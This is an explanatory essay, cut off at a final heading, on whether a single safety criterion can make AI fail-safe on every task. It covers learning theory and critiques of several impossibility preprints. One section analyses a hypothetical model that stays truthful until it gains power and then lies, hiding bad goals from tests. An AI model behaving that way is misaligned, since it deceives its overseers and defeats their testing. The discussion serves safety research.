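# Can one safety criterion guarantee fail-safe AI behaviour on every task? The limiting theorems and what they leave possible

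## What it would mean for one safety criterion to cover every task

AI safety studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through error, misuse or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Part of the field looks for arguments, ideally proofs, which guarantee that a system with some stated property will stay within acceptable bounds. Such a property is a safety criterion, a formally stated condition that designers impose on a system or its behaviour to make it safe. Examples are "take no action outside this approved list" and "hand the decision to a person whenever the estimated chance of harm exceeds one in a thousand". A task, such as sorting post or running a ventilator in intensive care, is a set of possible situations together with what counts as acceptable behaviour in each.

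Most safety criteria are written for a particular task. A single criterion for every task would be much more ambitious. Any system that met it would fail harmlessly on every cognitive task, including tasks that nobody had in mind when writing the criterion. The system could still make mistakes or not know what to do, but neither would hurt anyone, which is roughly what engineers mean by "fail-safe".

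### One criterion for all tasks, or a criterion for each

The statement that some criterion works for every task is different from the statement that every task has some criterion that works for it. Logicians write the first as ∃c ∀t W(c, t) and the second as ∀t ∃c W(c, t), where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and W(c, t) means that any system meeting criterion c is fail-safe on task t. Only the order of the quantifiers ∃ and ∀ differs, but the second statement allows a different criterion for each task.

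Two tasks are enough to show that the statements differ. Suppose a factory makes a control box that opens or shuts a valve on instructions from a remote sensor. One customer fits the box to a gas line that feeds a burner, and another fits the same box to a chemical reactor's cooling-water pipe. If the sensor's signal is lost, the only harmless response on the gas line is to shut the valve, and on the cooling line it is to open it. Each task has a good criterion ("shut on loss of signal", "open on loss of signal"), so the weaker statement holds.

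The stronger one does not. The box receives the same input, silence, in both places, and must either shut the valve or open it. If it shuts the valve on the cooling line, the reactor overheats; if it opens the valve on the gas line, gas escapes. Choosing at random does not help, because a box that shuts the valve with probability p fails on the cooling line with probability p and on the gas line with probability 1 − p, and one of those is at least a half. The only criterion that covers both tasks is one that no box can meet, so it covers them only vacuously. A serious version of the claim must therefore require that some system can satisfy the criterion.

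A switch that indicates which pipe the box is on solves the problem in this case, because the combined rule "shut on gas, open on cooling water" works for both customers. In general, separate criteria can be combined into one whenever the tasks form a short list and the system can tell which task it faces. This fails when the system can't distinguish two tasks that need opposite responses, or when the list of tasks is endless and no finite rule covers it. Anyone who claims a criterion for all cognitive tasks needs to argue that neither problem arises.

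### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

Railway engineers built fail-safe behaviour into hardware long before anyone wanted it in software. In the US signalling rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Principle, closed circuit* describes a circuit that normally carries current and, when interrupted, puts the equipment it controls into the most restrictive condition. A signal built this way needs power to show green. If a wire breaks or the battery runs down, a relay drops out and the signal turns red. On older semaphore signals, the arm falls to "danger" under its own weight.

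The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair* of signal systems require this design for almost every control circuit that affects train safety. They also require a signal to show its most restrictive aspect when a train occupies the stretch of track ahead, and a failed lamp must never make a signal look more permissive than intended.

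The design depends on engineers knowing a safe state in advance and on the system going to that state by default when nobody intervenes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Positive Train Control Systems* (2016), which governs automatic braking, defines a safe state as one that cannot cause death, injury, illness or damage when the system fails, and a stationary train usually meets that definition.

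Even so, the protection covers only the failures that the designers allowed for. A stray wire that feeds current into the relay can hold a signal at green, which signal engineers call a wrong-side failure. The equipment detects a train when the train's wheels connect the two rails electrically, and rust, sand or grease can prevent that contact. The Code of Federal Regulations excuses the railway from the detection requirement in that case if it takes other precautions wherever it knows of the condition.

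An aircraft in flight cannot fall back to a safe stop, as a train can at a red signal, because switching everything off at 10,000 metres would cause an accident. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, uses "fail-safe" in a different sense. The designer must assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however improbable that is, and must ensure that the failure is not catastrophic. A failure normally counts as catastrophic if it prevents continued safe flight and landing. The usual safeguards are backup systems, separation (so that one fault does not cause the next), warnings and crew procedures. If a combination of failures could still bring an aircraft down, the FAA wants it to be so improbable that nobody expects it to happen in the whole service life of all aircraft of that type.

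Engineers call a system fail-operational if it keeps working after a fault. The word "fail-safe" is more useful in its broader sense, that failure does no harm, whether the system stops or keeps working. An AI system that refuses every request would be safe on some cognitive tasks but not others. It can stop drafting a letter mid-sentence without hurting anyone, but if it stops adjusting a ventilator, the patient could die.

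### How learning theorists state a guarantee

Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour by hand. They collect training data, which are examples of situations and often of good responses, and an algorithm adjusts the system until it does well on them. To prove anything about what the system will do next, theorists usually assume a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible situation. The algorithm chooses a rule for the system's behaviour from a set called the hypothesis class. The rule's error probability is the chance that it produces unacceptable behaviour in a new situation drawn from the distribution.

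The standard guarantee is then that, with probability at least 1 − δ (delta), the error is at most ε (epsilon). Here ε limits how often the system goes wrong in use. δ limits the chance that the examples were unrepresentative, in which case the error may exceed ε.

Testing gives the simplest example. If a system's true error probability is above ε, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent situations is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this bound is just under 0.05. So a developer who rejects any system that makes even one error in 3,000 trials has less than a 5% chance (δ = 0.05) of passing a given system whose error probability is above 0.001. Making ε a thousand times smaller would require about three million error-free trials for the same δ.

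This is an average-case guarantee, because ε averages over situations. A system can satisfy it and still fail every time on one rare input, and an attacker who finds that input will keep sending it. A worst-case guarantee has to hold for the least favourable input or task that the assumptions allow. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) ties safety to the worst case and models it as a game against an ideal adversary. That standard is demanding, but a guarantee about every task seems to require it, at least for the choice of task.

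A uniform guarantee is one bound, fixed in advance, that holds for every task in a stated class. This is stronger than having a separate bound for each task. For example, in an endless series of sorting tasks, task k might contain k unrelated exceptions, each of which the system can learn only by seeing it. Every task can be learned from some number of examples, but there is no uniform guarantee because no single number is enough for the whole series. A system that has seen n examples cannot know all n + 1 exceptions in task n + 1.

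### Four jobs for a criterion

The criterion "Behave acceptably in whatever task you face" covers every task by definition, but it is useless because it doesn't specify what acceptable behaviour is, and the valve example shows that there may be no system able to comply. A useful criterion must be one that somebody can state, a system can learn, somebody can check the system against, and the system can act on.

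A single safety criterion for every task has to define what counts as harmless before the outcome is known. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The work is harmless according to present knowledge. If a new pathogen then emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, the same help becomes dangerous. A criterion that refers to consequences therefore depends on facts that the people who write it may not have, and in this example on a fact that does not exist yet.

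Learning has to work from finitely many examples and carry over to situations they leave out. A tester, a regulator or another program does the checking. A checking procedure is sound if it never passes a system that violates the criterion. The 3,000-trial test above is not sound, because it passes some systems that do. For sufficiently general programs, no procedure can correctly decide in every case whether a program meets the criterion. Computer scientists call this limit undecidability.

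Acting on the criterion is the easiest part to overlook. The system must have a harmless action available, and something must trigger that action in time. In the railway signal, the loss of power is the trigger, so the signal does not need to detect its own failure. An AI system that is confidently wrong provides no such trigger. It is more like the signal with the stray wire, which shows green because its relay still receives power.

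A guarantee that people can rely on needs all four, so an impossibility theorem about any one of them can be enough to rule out the guarantee, if the theorem's assumptions fit the case. A positive result about one doesn't establish the others. For example, a proof that a system can learn a criterion doesn't show that anybody could have written down the right one.

### A proposed universal criterion and the case against one

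At least one preprint explicitly defends the claim in its strong form. In *AI alignment boundaries*, Spasokukotskiy (2024) classifies methods of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) by their algorithmic principles. The preprint compares the limits of each class with the complexity of cognitive tasks on a single scale, which yields a range of safe operation for each approach. According to the abstract, the limits form "a distinct data row", and extending that row gives an improved criterion and a new class of alignment that "resembles being failsafe for all actual cognitive tasks". The preprint also proposes an algorithm feature to implement this class.

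In a revised abstract, Spasokukotskiy adds constraints from the distribution of power in society and describes task complexity as a proxy, a measurable stand-in that makes such different constraints comparable. Spasokukotskiy also states the result more firmly, replacing "resembles" with "characterized by fail-safety".

Both abstracts extrapolate from a pattern, and neither mentions a theorem. An extrapolation can suggest good conjectures, but it supports a statement about all tasks only if there is some reason for the pattern to continue, and the fact that a few tasks fit the pattern is not such a reason. The choice of complexity as the scale raises another difficulty, because the two valve tasks are equally simple but need opposite defaults. A criterion based on complexity alone would treat them alike and fail on one of them, although the abstracts do not say that the criterion uses only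 complexity. The word "actual" may narrow the claim considerably, though, since a theorem about the worst of all conceivable tasks does not refute a claim about the tasks that people really set.

Großmann, writing in November 2026, takes the opposite view and argues for three theses. First, alignment is not well defined, because human values conflict, change over time and may shift under the influence of AI itself. Second, even with a concrete target, alignment is not solvable, meaning that no general guarantee is available across open-ended conditions of use. Third, alignment would not be sufficient, because systems that are each aligned can still produce harmful results together. On this view, safety is a continuing task, and verifying any single property of a model would not complete it.

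The second thesis bears most directly on a universal criterion, and it is more limited than the paper's title suggests. Großmann grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, which amounts to accepting that some tasks have criteria that work while denying that one criterion works for all. The support comes largely from other researchers' worst-case theorems, and Großmann notes that these do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Another argument, from scale, does not depend on the worst case. At a million uses a day, an error probability of one in a thousand means about a thousand failures daily. This is a reason not to settle for a small ε, but a much weaker one if each failure is harmless, as a fail-safe criterion would ensure.

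The evidence for the third thesis is weaker. Großmann cites experiments in which groups of AI agents did worse on ethical measures than single agents, or moved towards positions opposed to their members' defaults, but concedes that none of the studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. As a matter of logic, though, a criterion that constrains one system on one task at a time need not constrain what many such systems do to one another.

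Großmann's case draws on many impossibility theorems, which a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy sorts into five kinds by mechanism. Deduction results limit what formal proof and computation can settle, and induction results limit what can be learned from finite experience. Indistinguishability results concern different causes that produce identical data. Tradeoff results show that several desirable properties cannot hold at once, and intractability results concern problems that are solvable in principle but need too much time or memory. The survey concludes that the deduction results rule out 100% guarantees of security, but also that some theorems are too specific, or rest on unstated assumptions that limit where they apply.

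## What no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems are the best known of what Brcic and Yampolskiy call induction results in their survey. Loosely stated, they show that no learning method succeeds on every task. This seems to imply that no system can learn to behave safely on every task, and several writers on AI alignment have argued along similar lines. Whether the conclusion follows depends on each argument's assumptions about tasks and training.

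### Eight situations and five labels

Suppose a warehouse robot has to learn when it is safe to keep moving. It detects three yes-or-no facts: whether a person is within reach, whether its load is heavy and whether the floor is wet. That makes 2³ = 8 possible situations, each safe or unsafe. A supervisor labels five of them. The other three can be safe or unsafe in any combination, so there are also eight ways to complete the list, all consistent with the supervisor's labels.

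Whatever the robot predicts for the three remaining situations, one completion matches all three predictions, three contradict one prediction, three contradict two, and one contradicts all three. The robot therefore makes 0 + 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 mistakes over the eight completions, an average of 1.5 mistakes in three predictions, which is the same average as tossing a coin.

Suppose the five labels fit a simple rule, "unsafe when a person is within reach". A sensible learner applies the rule to the other three situations, while a perverse learner applies the opposite rule to them. Both agree with the supervisor on all five labels, and both get half of the other three situations right when averaged over every possible way of labelling them, so the five labels alone give no reason to prefer the sensible learner.

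The count treats both kinds of mistake alike, but their consequences differ. If the robot calls a safe situation unsafe, it stops unnecessarily, but the opposite mistake can injure someone. A robot that treats every unlabelled situation as unsafe never makes the dangerous mistake, whichever completion is true. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, note that the theorems need not hold when errors are scored differently. A robot may therefore be able to avoid the theorems' limits by refusing to act when unsure, provided that stopping is harmless.

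### Wolpert's theorem about averages

David Wolpert proved the general version in the 1990s. It concerns off-training-set error, meaning error on situations that the training data do not contain. Call a complete assignment of correct labels a target, and suppose that all targets are equally probable. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the result as

E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B),

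where d is the training data, A and B are any two learning algorithms, and Φ is the expected error outside d. With two labels and equally bad mistakes, both sides equal one half. The reason is the same as in the robot example. If all targets are equally probable, the labels in the data carry no information about any other label, so every prediction has a 50% chance of being wrong.

One odd consequence of the theorem is that cross-validation and anti-cross-validation perform equally well when averaged over all targets. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the data, trains several candidate algorithms on the rest and picks the one that does best on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but picks the one that does worst.

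Wolpert uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms and does not claim that all targets really are equally probable. When the distribution isn't uniform, a companion formula shows that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of targets. In the robot example, expected error is the sum Σ pᵢeᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of completion i and eᵢ is the share of wrong predictions if that completion is true. Suppose the completion that follows the "person within reach" rule has probability one half, and the other seven share the rest equally. The sensible learner then has an expected error of about 29% and the perverse one about 71%. The five labels are the same as before, so the difference comes entirely from the probabilities assigned to the completions.

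### The worst case

An average over targets is not enough for a guarantee about every task. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, prove a no-free-lunch theorem about the worst case. Take any algorithm that learns to sort situations into two classes, and give it m examples, where m is less than half the number of possible situations. Then there is a distribution over labelled situations for which

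- some rule makes no errors at all, and
- with probability at least 1/7 over the choice of examples, the rule that the algorithm learns has an error probability of at least 1/8.

The first condition means the task is perfectly learnable. A learner that happened to consider only the correct rule would succeed without seeing any examples.

The proof uses 2m equally likely situations and all 2²ᵐ ways of labelling them. The m examples cover at most half of these situations. Take any situation v that they miss, and pair up the labellings so that the two in each pair differ only at v. The examples are identical under both labellings, so the algorithm makes the same prediction for v, which is wrong under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, the algorithm is therefore wrong about each missed situation half the time. Since missed situations make up at least half the total, the average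 error is at least ½ × ½ = ¼, and some labelling must have an error at least as large as the average.

The last step uses the expected error of ¼ to bound p, the probability that the error is 1/8 or more. The error is at most 1 in those cases and below 1/8 otherwise, so its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For that to reach ¼, p must be at least 1/7. Hirata (2025) formalised the theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* so that a computer can check it.

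The constants look mild because the proof uses only twice as many situations as examples. If there are at least k times as many situations as examples, for a whole number k of 2 or more, the expected error on the worst target is at least ½ − 1/(2k), which is 0.495 for k = 100. With 300 yes-or-no input features, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible situations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the bound is practically one half for any real training set.

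This theorem makes no assumption about which targets are common. Its proof averages over labellings only to show that a bad one exists. The theorem therefore refutes one version of the universal claim. Suppose a criterion required a system to learn any two-way distinction between safe and unsafe situations, from a number of examples fixed in advance, with an error below 1/8 at least 90% of the time. No learner could meet it if there were more than twice as many possible situations as examples. The theorem does not rule out learners that eventually reach this accuracy, after a number of examples that depends on the target.

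The theorem also allows a developer to detect that a learner has failed. The bad distribution supplies both the training examples and the situations the system meets in use, so the developer can test the trained system on 3,000 fresh labelled situations drawn from it, as in the previous section. A system with an error probability of 1/8 would almost certainly fail this test. If the developer then scraps it, the failed learning has hurt nobody. This protection depends on the situations in use resembling those in the test, and it limits only the average error.

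### Guarantees relative to a chosen model

The usual objection to Wolpert's theorem is that its average describes what an earlier analysis by Rao and colleagues, quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, calls "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". The philosopher Gerhard Schurz makes a similar point about endless sequences of zeros and ones. If every sequence of a given length is equally probable, then with probability 1 no computer program can generate the full sequence. Unsurprisingly, all methods do equally badly at predicting such a sequence.

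Wolpert replies that denying the world is uniform does not help, because a non-uniform world could favour any algorithm, including the perverse one. He therefore holds that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert must instead justify the uniform distribution, and they doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to whole learning situations. Their objection succeeds against the claim that all algorithms are equivalent. Wolpert's challenge still has some force against a developer who promises safe behaviour on every task, since that promise requires an explanation of why the tasks suit the learner.

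Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker statement, that every algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. This does not make all algorithms equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Gordon Belot's results on predicting sequences, in which every method has a rival that succeeds in all the same cases and more, so some methods are strictly better than others but none is best.

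They also point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model (here, a hypothesis class) supplied by the user. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks whichever rule in the class makes the fewest errors on the training data. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's error is at most ε above that of the best rule in the class. This guarantee holds for every distribution of situations, but it only compares the chosen rule with others in the class.

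A numerical example shows how much a class can help. Suppose the class contains a million rules and one of them is perfect. The bound from the testing example, (1 − ε)ᵐ for m examples, applies to each bad rule separately, so the chance that at least one bad rule passes all m examples is less than a million times that bound. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, about 17,000 examples are enough. Testing a single rule to the same standard took 3,000, so choosing among a million requires fewer than six times as many.

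The no-free-lunch proof needs every labelling of 2m situations to be possible, so it fails for a restricted class of rules that excludes some of them. For example, no rule of the form "unsafe above temperature a" can label the cooler of two situations unsafe and the hotter one safe. The VC dimension of a class (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of situations that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for these temperature rules and 4 for rules that draw a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that, for two-way classification, a class has a uniform learning guarantee exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The class of all rules on an infinite set of situations has infinite VC dimension.

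For safety, the guarantee's weakness is that it only compares the chosen rule with the best rule in the class. More examples narrow the gap between the two but don't reduce the best rule's own error, which could be large if the class leaves out whatever makes a situation dangerous. A larger class makes that omission less likely but increases the number of examples the guarantee requires. Designers use knowledge of the task to settle this trade-off, and a criterion for all tasks cannot count on having that knowledge.

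### The bias that networks and data share

Neural networks, which underlie most current AI systems, complicate this account. A large network can fit almost any labels on its training set, so its hypothesis class excludes very little. Sterkenburg acknowledges that the standard theory seems poorly suited to explaining why such networks still do well on new data. The networks' inductive bias must come largely from the architecture and the training procedure.

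Goldblum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* that the bias is towards simplicity and that real data share it. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. There are few short programs, so almost all possible data are complex. Fewer than one in a million strings of n zeros and ones have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string. Real data sets, by contrast, can often be compressed a great deal.

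In their experiments, networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated fields, and language models tended to generate simple sequences even when their parameters were random. If the targets people care about are mostly simple, and networks favour simple rules, then a single kind of learner can do well on a huge range of tasks without contradicting any no-free-lunch theorem. These results are good evidence against the idea that every task needs its own algorithm, but they come from tasks that researchers chose to study, and they concern accuracy rather than safety.

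Simplicity may even work against safety. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) draws on a theory that Bayesian learning can favour a simpler, less accurate model over a more complex, accurate one. Because human values are complicated, the paper argues, many sets of training data could lead to simplistic and dangerous solutions. For instance, the rule "keep moving unless the supervisor objects" might fit the robot's training data nearly as well as a true account of what injures people, and it is much shorter. The paper argues that such failures are possible but does not estimate how often they happen.

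Despite these replies, every learner still needs an inductive bias, and the data alone cannot justify that bias. Collecting more data leaves fewer situations unlabelled, but the same argument applies to those that remain. Evidence that a bias worked on past tasks supports using it on the next task only if that task is similar. People have the same limitation and still learn. A universal safety criterion that relies on learning must therefore include an explicit assumption about tasks, because without one the worst-case theorem rules it out.

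### Finite evidence and later misbehaviour

In the article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Arvan (2025) applies a related argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie. The model would behave the same way under either rule until that moment, so no earlier test could show which one it had learned. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later date. Arvan concludes that researchers can never reliably show that a model is aligned, whether by testing its behaviour or by studying its internal workings.

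The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same puzzle about ordinary objects in 1954. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", which means green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the comparison with gravity, since all observations so far also fit a theory in which gravity stops next year. If the existence of such alternatives made a prediction unreliable, nobody could rely on a bridge or a medicine either.

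It would also defeat Arvan's own recommendation, which is to control AI systems the way societies control people, through policing, military force and social incentives. The evidence that deterrence works is also finite, so it is consistent with the hypothesis that deterrence will stop working next January.

Infinitely many alternatives can have a small total probability, so their number matters less than it seems. Suppose someone gives probability ½ to the rule "always truthful", ¼ to "truthful until year 1", ⅛ to "truthful until year 2" and so on. After ten years without a lie, infinitely many rules that later switch to lying still fit the evidence, but their total probability has dropped from a half to about one in a thousand. Someone who started with different probabilities would get a different answer, and the data cannot show whose starting probabilities were right. This dependence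 on starting assumptions is the lesson of the no-free-lunch theorems that still holds, and it is far from showing that misbehaviour is likely.

Arvan makes a better argument in the same article, pointing out that language models have never had power over humanity, that they can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and that a system with bad goals would do best to hide them. The rule "truthful until I have power" then differs from the rules with arbitrary dates because there is a reason why a system might follow it and because no test triggers the switch. If someone thinks this rule is one-ninth as likely as honesty, the ratio is still one to nine after a million tests in which the system has no power and both rules predict truthful answers. We have no similar reason to expect gravity to change. The LessWrong post also distinguishes AI from gravity, but on the ground that learning algorithms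 can have complex unintended effects, which make the simplest explanation of a model's behaviour less trustworthy.

This argument concerns one specific alternative, and evidence other than behavioural tests could count against it. A commenter on the LessWrong post gives the example of circuits that divide numbers. Nobody could test every pair of inputs in a lifetime, so Arvan's reasoning would imply that no divider can be trusted. After a faulty divider led to a recall that cost Intel $475 million in 1994, the company turned to formal verification, which proves properties of a design mathematically. According to the commenter, Intel then went thirty years without another major recall over a design error. The comparison is limited because engineers design a divider part by part and know exactly what it should compute, and neither is true of a language model's honesty. But it does show that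 engineers can sometimes establish how a system behaves across a set of cases too large to test.

### Small targets and directed search

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims to show that safe machine learning is logically impossible. The argument starts from an "enumeration paradox". Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for good behaviour, but to teach a system those rules they need comprehensive examples, which they could not produce without the list.

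The paradox is wrong to require that examples be "comprehensive". People can often judge individual cases without being able to state the rule behind their judgements, and a learner with a suitable bias can generalise from those cases to others. In the earlier calculation, 17,000 examples were enough to pick a nearly correct rule from a million, even if the number of situations is infinite. Examples would have to cover every situation only if the label of one told the learner nothing about any other, as in the random universe of Wolpert's average. The paradox still counts somewhat against perfect safety, because a nearly correct rule can miss an isolated exception.

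Yao next argues that safe systems are too rare to find. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so each network of a given design is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Lebesgue measure extends the idea of length, area and volume to such spaces. A line has measure zero in a plane, and a randomly chosen point has probability zero of landing on it. Yao claims that the set of robustly safe networks of a common type also has measure zero.

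In the proof, each network has a safety margin and counts as safe if that margin is at least ε. The argument is that some small change to the parameters always takes a safe network below ε, so no region of the parameter space is mostly safe. But according to the same proof, the margin varies continuously with the parameters. If a network has a margin of 2ε, every network close enough to it has a margin above ε, and these safe networks fill a region with positive volume. Even if there were unsafe networks arbitrarily close to every safe one, a region could still be mostly safe, just as every stretch of the number line contains fractions but the fractions take up none of its length.

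A further theorem is meant to extend the result from perfect safety to safety within a tolerance. Every system that satisfies a stricter tolerance also satisfies a looser one, but the theorem relies on the reverse.

Yao's own simulation suggests a more modest conclusion, since 186 of its 50,000 simple systems with random parameters (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01. Someone picking at random would need about 270 attempts on average to find one. The share could be far smaller for large networks and stricter standards, but that would only show that a random choice is unlikely to be safe, and developers do not choose parameters at random.

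Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that reduces a measured error. For example, a system with one parameter w and error (w − 3)² has its best value at the single point w = 3. A single point has measure zero, so random guessing has zero probability of hitting it exactly. If each step of gradient descent removes a fifth of the remaining distance, a search that starts ten units away is within 0.00015 of the best value after 50 steps. That is close enough if the safety criterion allows a margin of at least that size.

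Yao also has a theorem that training paths almost never meet the safe set. One of its axioms is that a typical training path does not meet sets as thin as the safe set is assumed to be. In effect, this assumes that training is not aimed at safety, which is the point in dispute. The paper makes the same assumption when it calculates that, if only one function of m yes-or-no inputs is safe, it is one among 2 to the power 2ᵐ, or about one in 10³⁰⁸ for ten inputs. The function that outputs "yes" when an odd number of its ten inputs are "yes" is equally rare, but an electronics student can build a circuit for it.

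Training moves a system towards whatever developers measure, so it doesn't steer the system away from a hazard that the measurement leaves out. Yao notes that a disaster with probability p turns up about once in 1/p independent samples, so ordinary data will rarely include a one-in-a-million event. Developers can stage dangerous situations instead of waiting for them, but they can only stage the ones they think of.

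In the theorem closest to the subject of a universal criterion, "No Universal Alignment Technique", Yao claims that for any list of techniques A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, each of which turns one system into another, some system π* remains unsafe whichever technique is applied. Yao builds π* so that, on inputs marked with the number k, it does the opposite of what technique Aₖ makes a known safe system do. This determines how π* behaves before a technique is applied, but the theorem is about how it behaves afterwards. A technique that replaces any system with one that always takes a safe default action makes π* safe, so the theorem is false as stated.

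That technique destroys everything useful about a system. A version of the theorem that required techniques to preserve usefulness might be true, but it would still show only that every list of techniques can be defeated by some specially built system. Developers choose which systems to build, and a technique that worked on every system they chose would be a great success.

### From what a network can represent to what it does

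A second preprint, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), argues from the flexibility of neural networks. According to the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network can match any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. Yao claims that almost all smooth functions are full of "catastrophes", points where a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. Because large networks can imitate these functions, Yao infers that almost all large networks are full of catastrophes too.

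The inference does not work. Fractions come arbitrarily close to every number on the line, and almost all of those numbers are irrational, yet no fraction is irrational. A family of functions can likewise approximate everything without sharing the typical features of what it approximates. The premise about smooth functions is doubtful too. The preprint attributes it to Whitney's theorem on singularities, but by that theorem, a typical smooth map from a plane to a plane has singularities only along curves of folds and at isolated cusps, not everywhere.

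The main theorem has another gap. Its premise is that a useful network must be capable of approximating catastrophic functions, but this doesn't imply its conclusion that the network must behave catastrophically. High-degree polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval, including very jagged ones, but a polynomial fitted to a smooth curve may be smooth. Similarly, the class of functions a network can approximate includes dangerous ones, but the network's behaviour depends on which function training selects. Yao tries to close the gap by arguing that real tasks themselves require catastrophic functions, citing adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny, deliberate changes that make a network give a badly wrong answer. But if the change is too small for a person to notice, the correct answer has usually stayed the same, so the instability comes from the network rather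 than the task.

The preprint's numbers are based on too loose a definition of catastrophe. In networks made of straight-line pieces, Yao counts the places where two pieces meet, even though only the slope changes there and the output does not jump. Yao then calculates that a network with 100 neurons and two inputs is "catastrophically unstable" over about 43% of its input space. A similar formula gives a maximum safe complexity of about 0.00003 neurons or parameters, which would make even a thermostat with one adjustable setting tens of thousands of times too complex to be safe.

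Yao concedes that training tends to find locally stable regions and that ordinary inputs are unlikely to trigger the predicted failures, but claims that attackers and unfamiliar situations still can. Adversarial examples are good evidence for this in many trained networks, and they would be a serious problem for any criterion that promised harmless behaviour on every input. However, the universal approximation theorem does not imply that every trained network has them.

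## Learning guarantees that hold for every target

No-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that does well on every task after a fixed number of examples. Several other theorems give guarantees that hold for every distribution, every computable sequence or every language on an infinite list. They are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because their guarantees are weaker in some way. For example, they may restrict the choice of rules or set no deadline for success. Their value for a universal safety criterion depends on which of these limitations they have.

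### One bound for every distribution

Suppose a machine is safe to run at temperatures between a and b, but nobody knows a or b. An engineer labels m temperatures as safe or unsafe. A cautious learner then lets the machine run only between the lowest and the highest temperature labelled safe. This range lies between a and b, so the learner never allows an unsafe temperature. Its only errors are unnecessary stops near a or b.

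We can define a strip at each end of the safe range, each with probability ε/2. The unnecessary stops can have a total probability above ε only if at least one strip contains none of the m examples, which happens with probability at most 2(1 − ε/2)ᵐ. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, about 7,400 examples are enough for any distribution of temperatures and any values of a and b.

There are infinitely many temperature ranges, so the earlier calculation for a class of a million rules doesn't apply. The guarantee depends instead on how many ways the rules can label a finite set of examples. Ranges can label 100 temperatures in only 5,051 of about 10³⁰ possible ways. They can label any two temperatures in all four ways, but no range makes the outer two of three temperatures safe and the middle one unsafe, so the class has VC dimension 2.

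If a class has VC dimension d, its rules can label m examples in at most mᵈ + 1 ways, which is far fewer than 2ᵐ when m is large. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used this fact to prove uniform convergence, which means that, given enough examples, every rule in the class simultaneously has an error rate on the data close to its true error probability. The proof compares two independent samples of m examples. For each labelling of the combined samples, the chance of a large difference between the two error rates shrinks exponentially with m. The number of labellings grows only polynomially, so the total chance of a large difference is small. The number of examples required is roughly proportional to d/ε² and does not depend on the distribution.

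As before, the bound depends on somebody choosing the class first. It gives no protection against a danger that no rule in the class describes. For example, the machine might vibrate dangerously at a single temperature in the middle of the range.

### Convergence without a deadline

The nearest-neighbour method judges a new situation by majority vote among the k most similar examples, without committing to a class of this kind. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that if k grows with the number of examples n, but more slowly than n (k = √n, for instance), the expected error converges to the lowest that any rule could achieve. This holds for every distribution over situations described by a fixed number of measurements, a property statisticians call universal consistency. A growing k averages out noise in the labels, and because k is a shrinking fraction of n, the neighbours get closer to the new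 situation.

In 1982, Luc Devroye showed that no rate of convergence holds for every distribution. For any learning method and any sequence of numbers that starts at 1/16 or less and falls to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which a perfect rule exists but the method's expected error never drops below that sequence. With the sequence 1/(16 + 16 log₁₀ n), for example, the expected error is still at least 0.6% after a billion examples. Such distributions spread their probability over an endless list of unrelated situations and put so much of it on rare ones that a sizeable share always remains unseen.

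A developer therefore can't calculate in advance how much data will be enough, but can still test the system on fresh examples after each round of training and release it only when it passes. If the chance of passing a system whose error exceeds ε is at most δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second and so on, the total chance of releasing such a system is at most δ, for every distribution. With a universally consistent method, the system will eventually pass a suitable test if some rule has an error well below ε, though the wait may be impractically long. This guarantee covers a very wide range of tasks, within the limits already noted for testing on fresh examples.

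### Predicting any computable sequence

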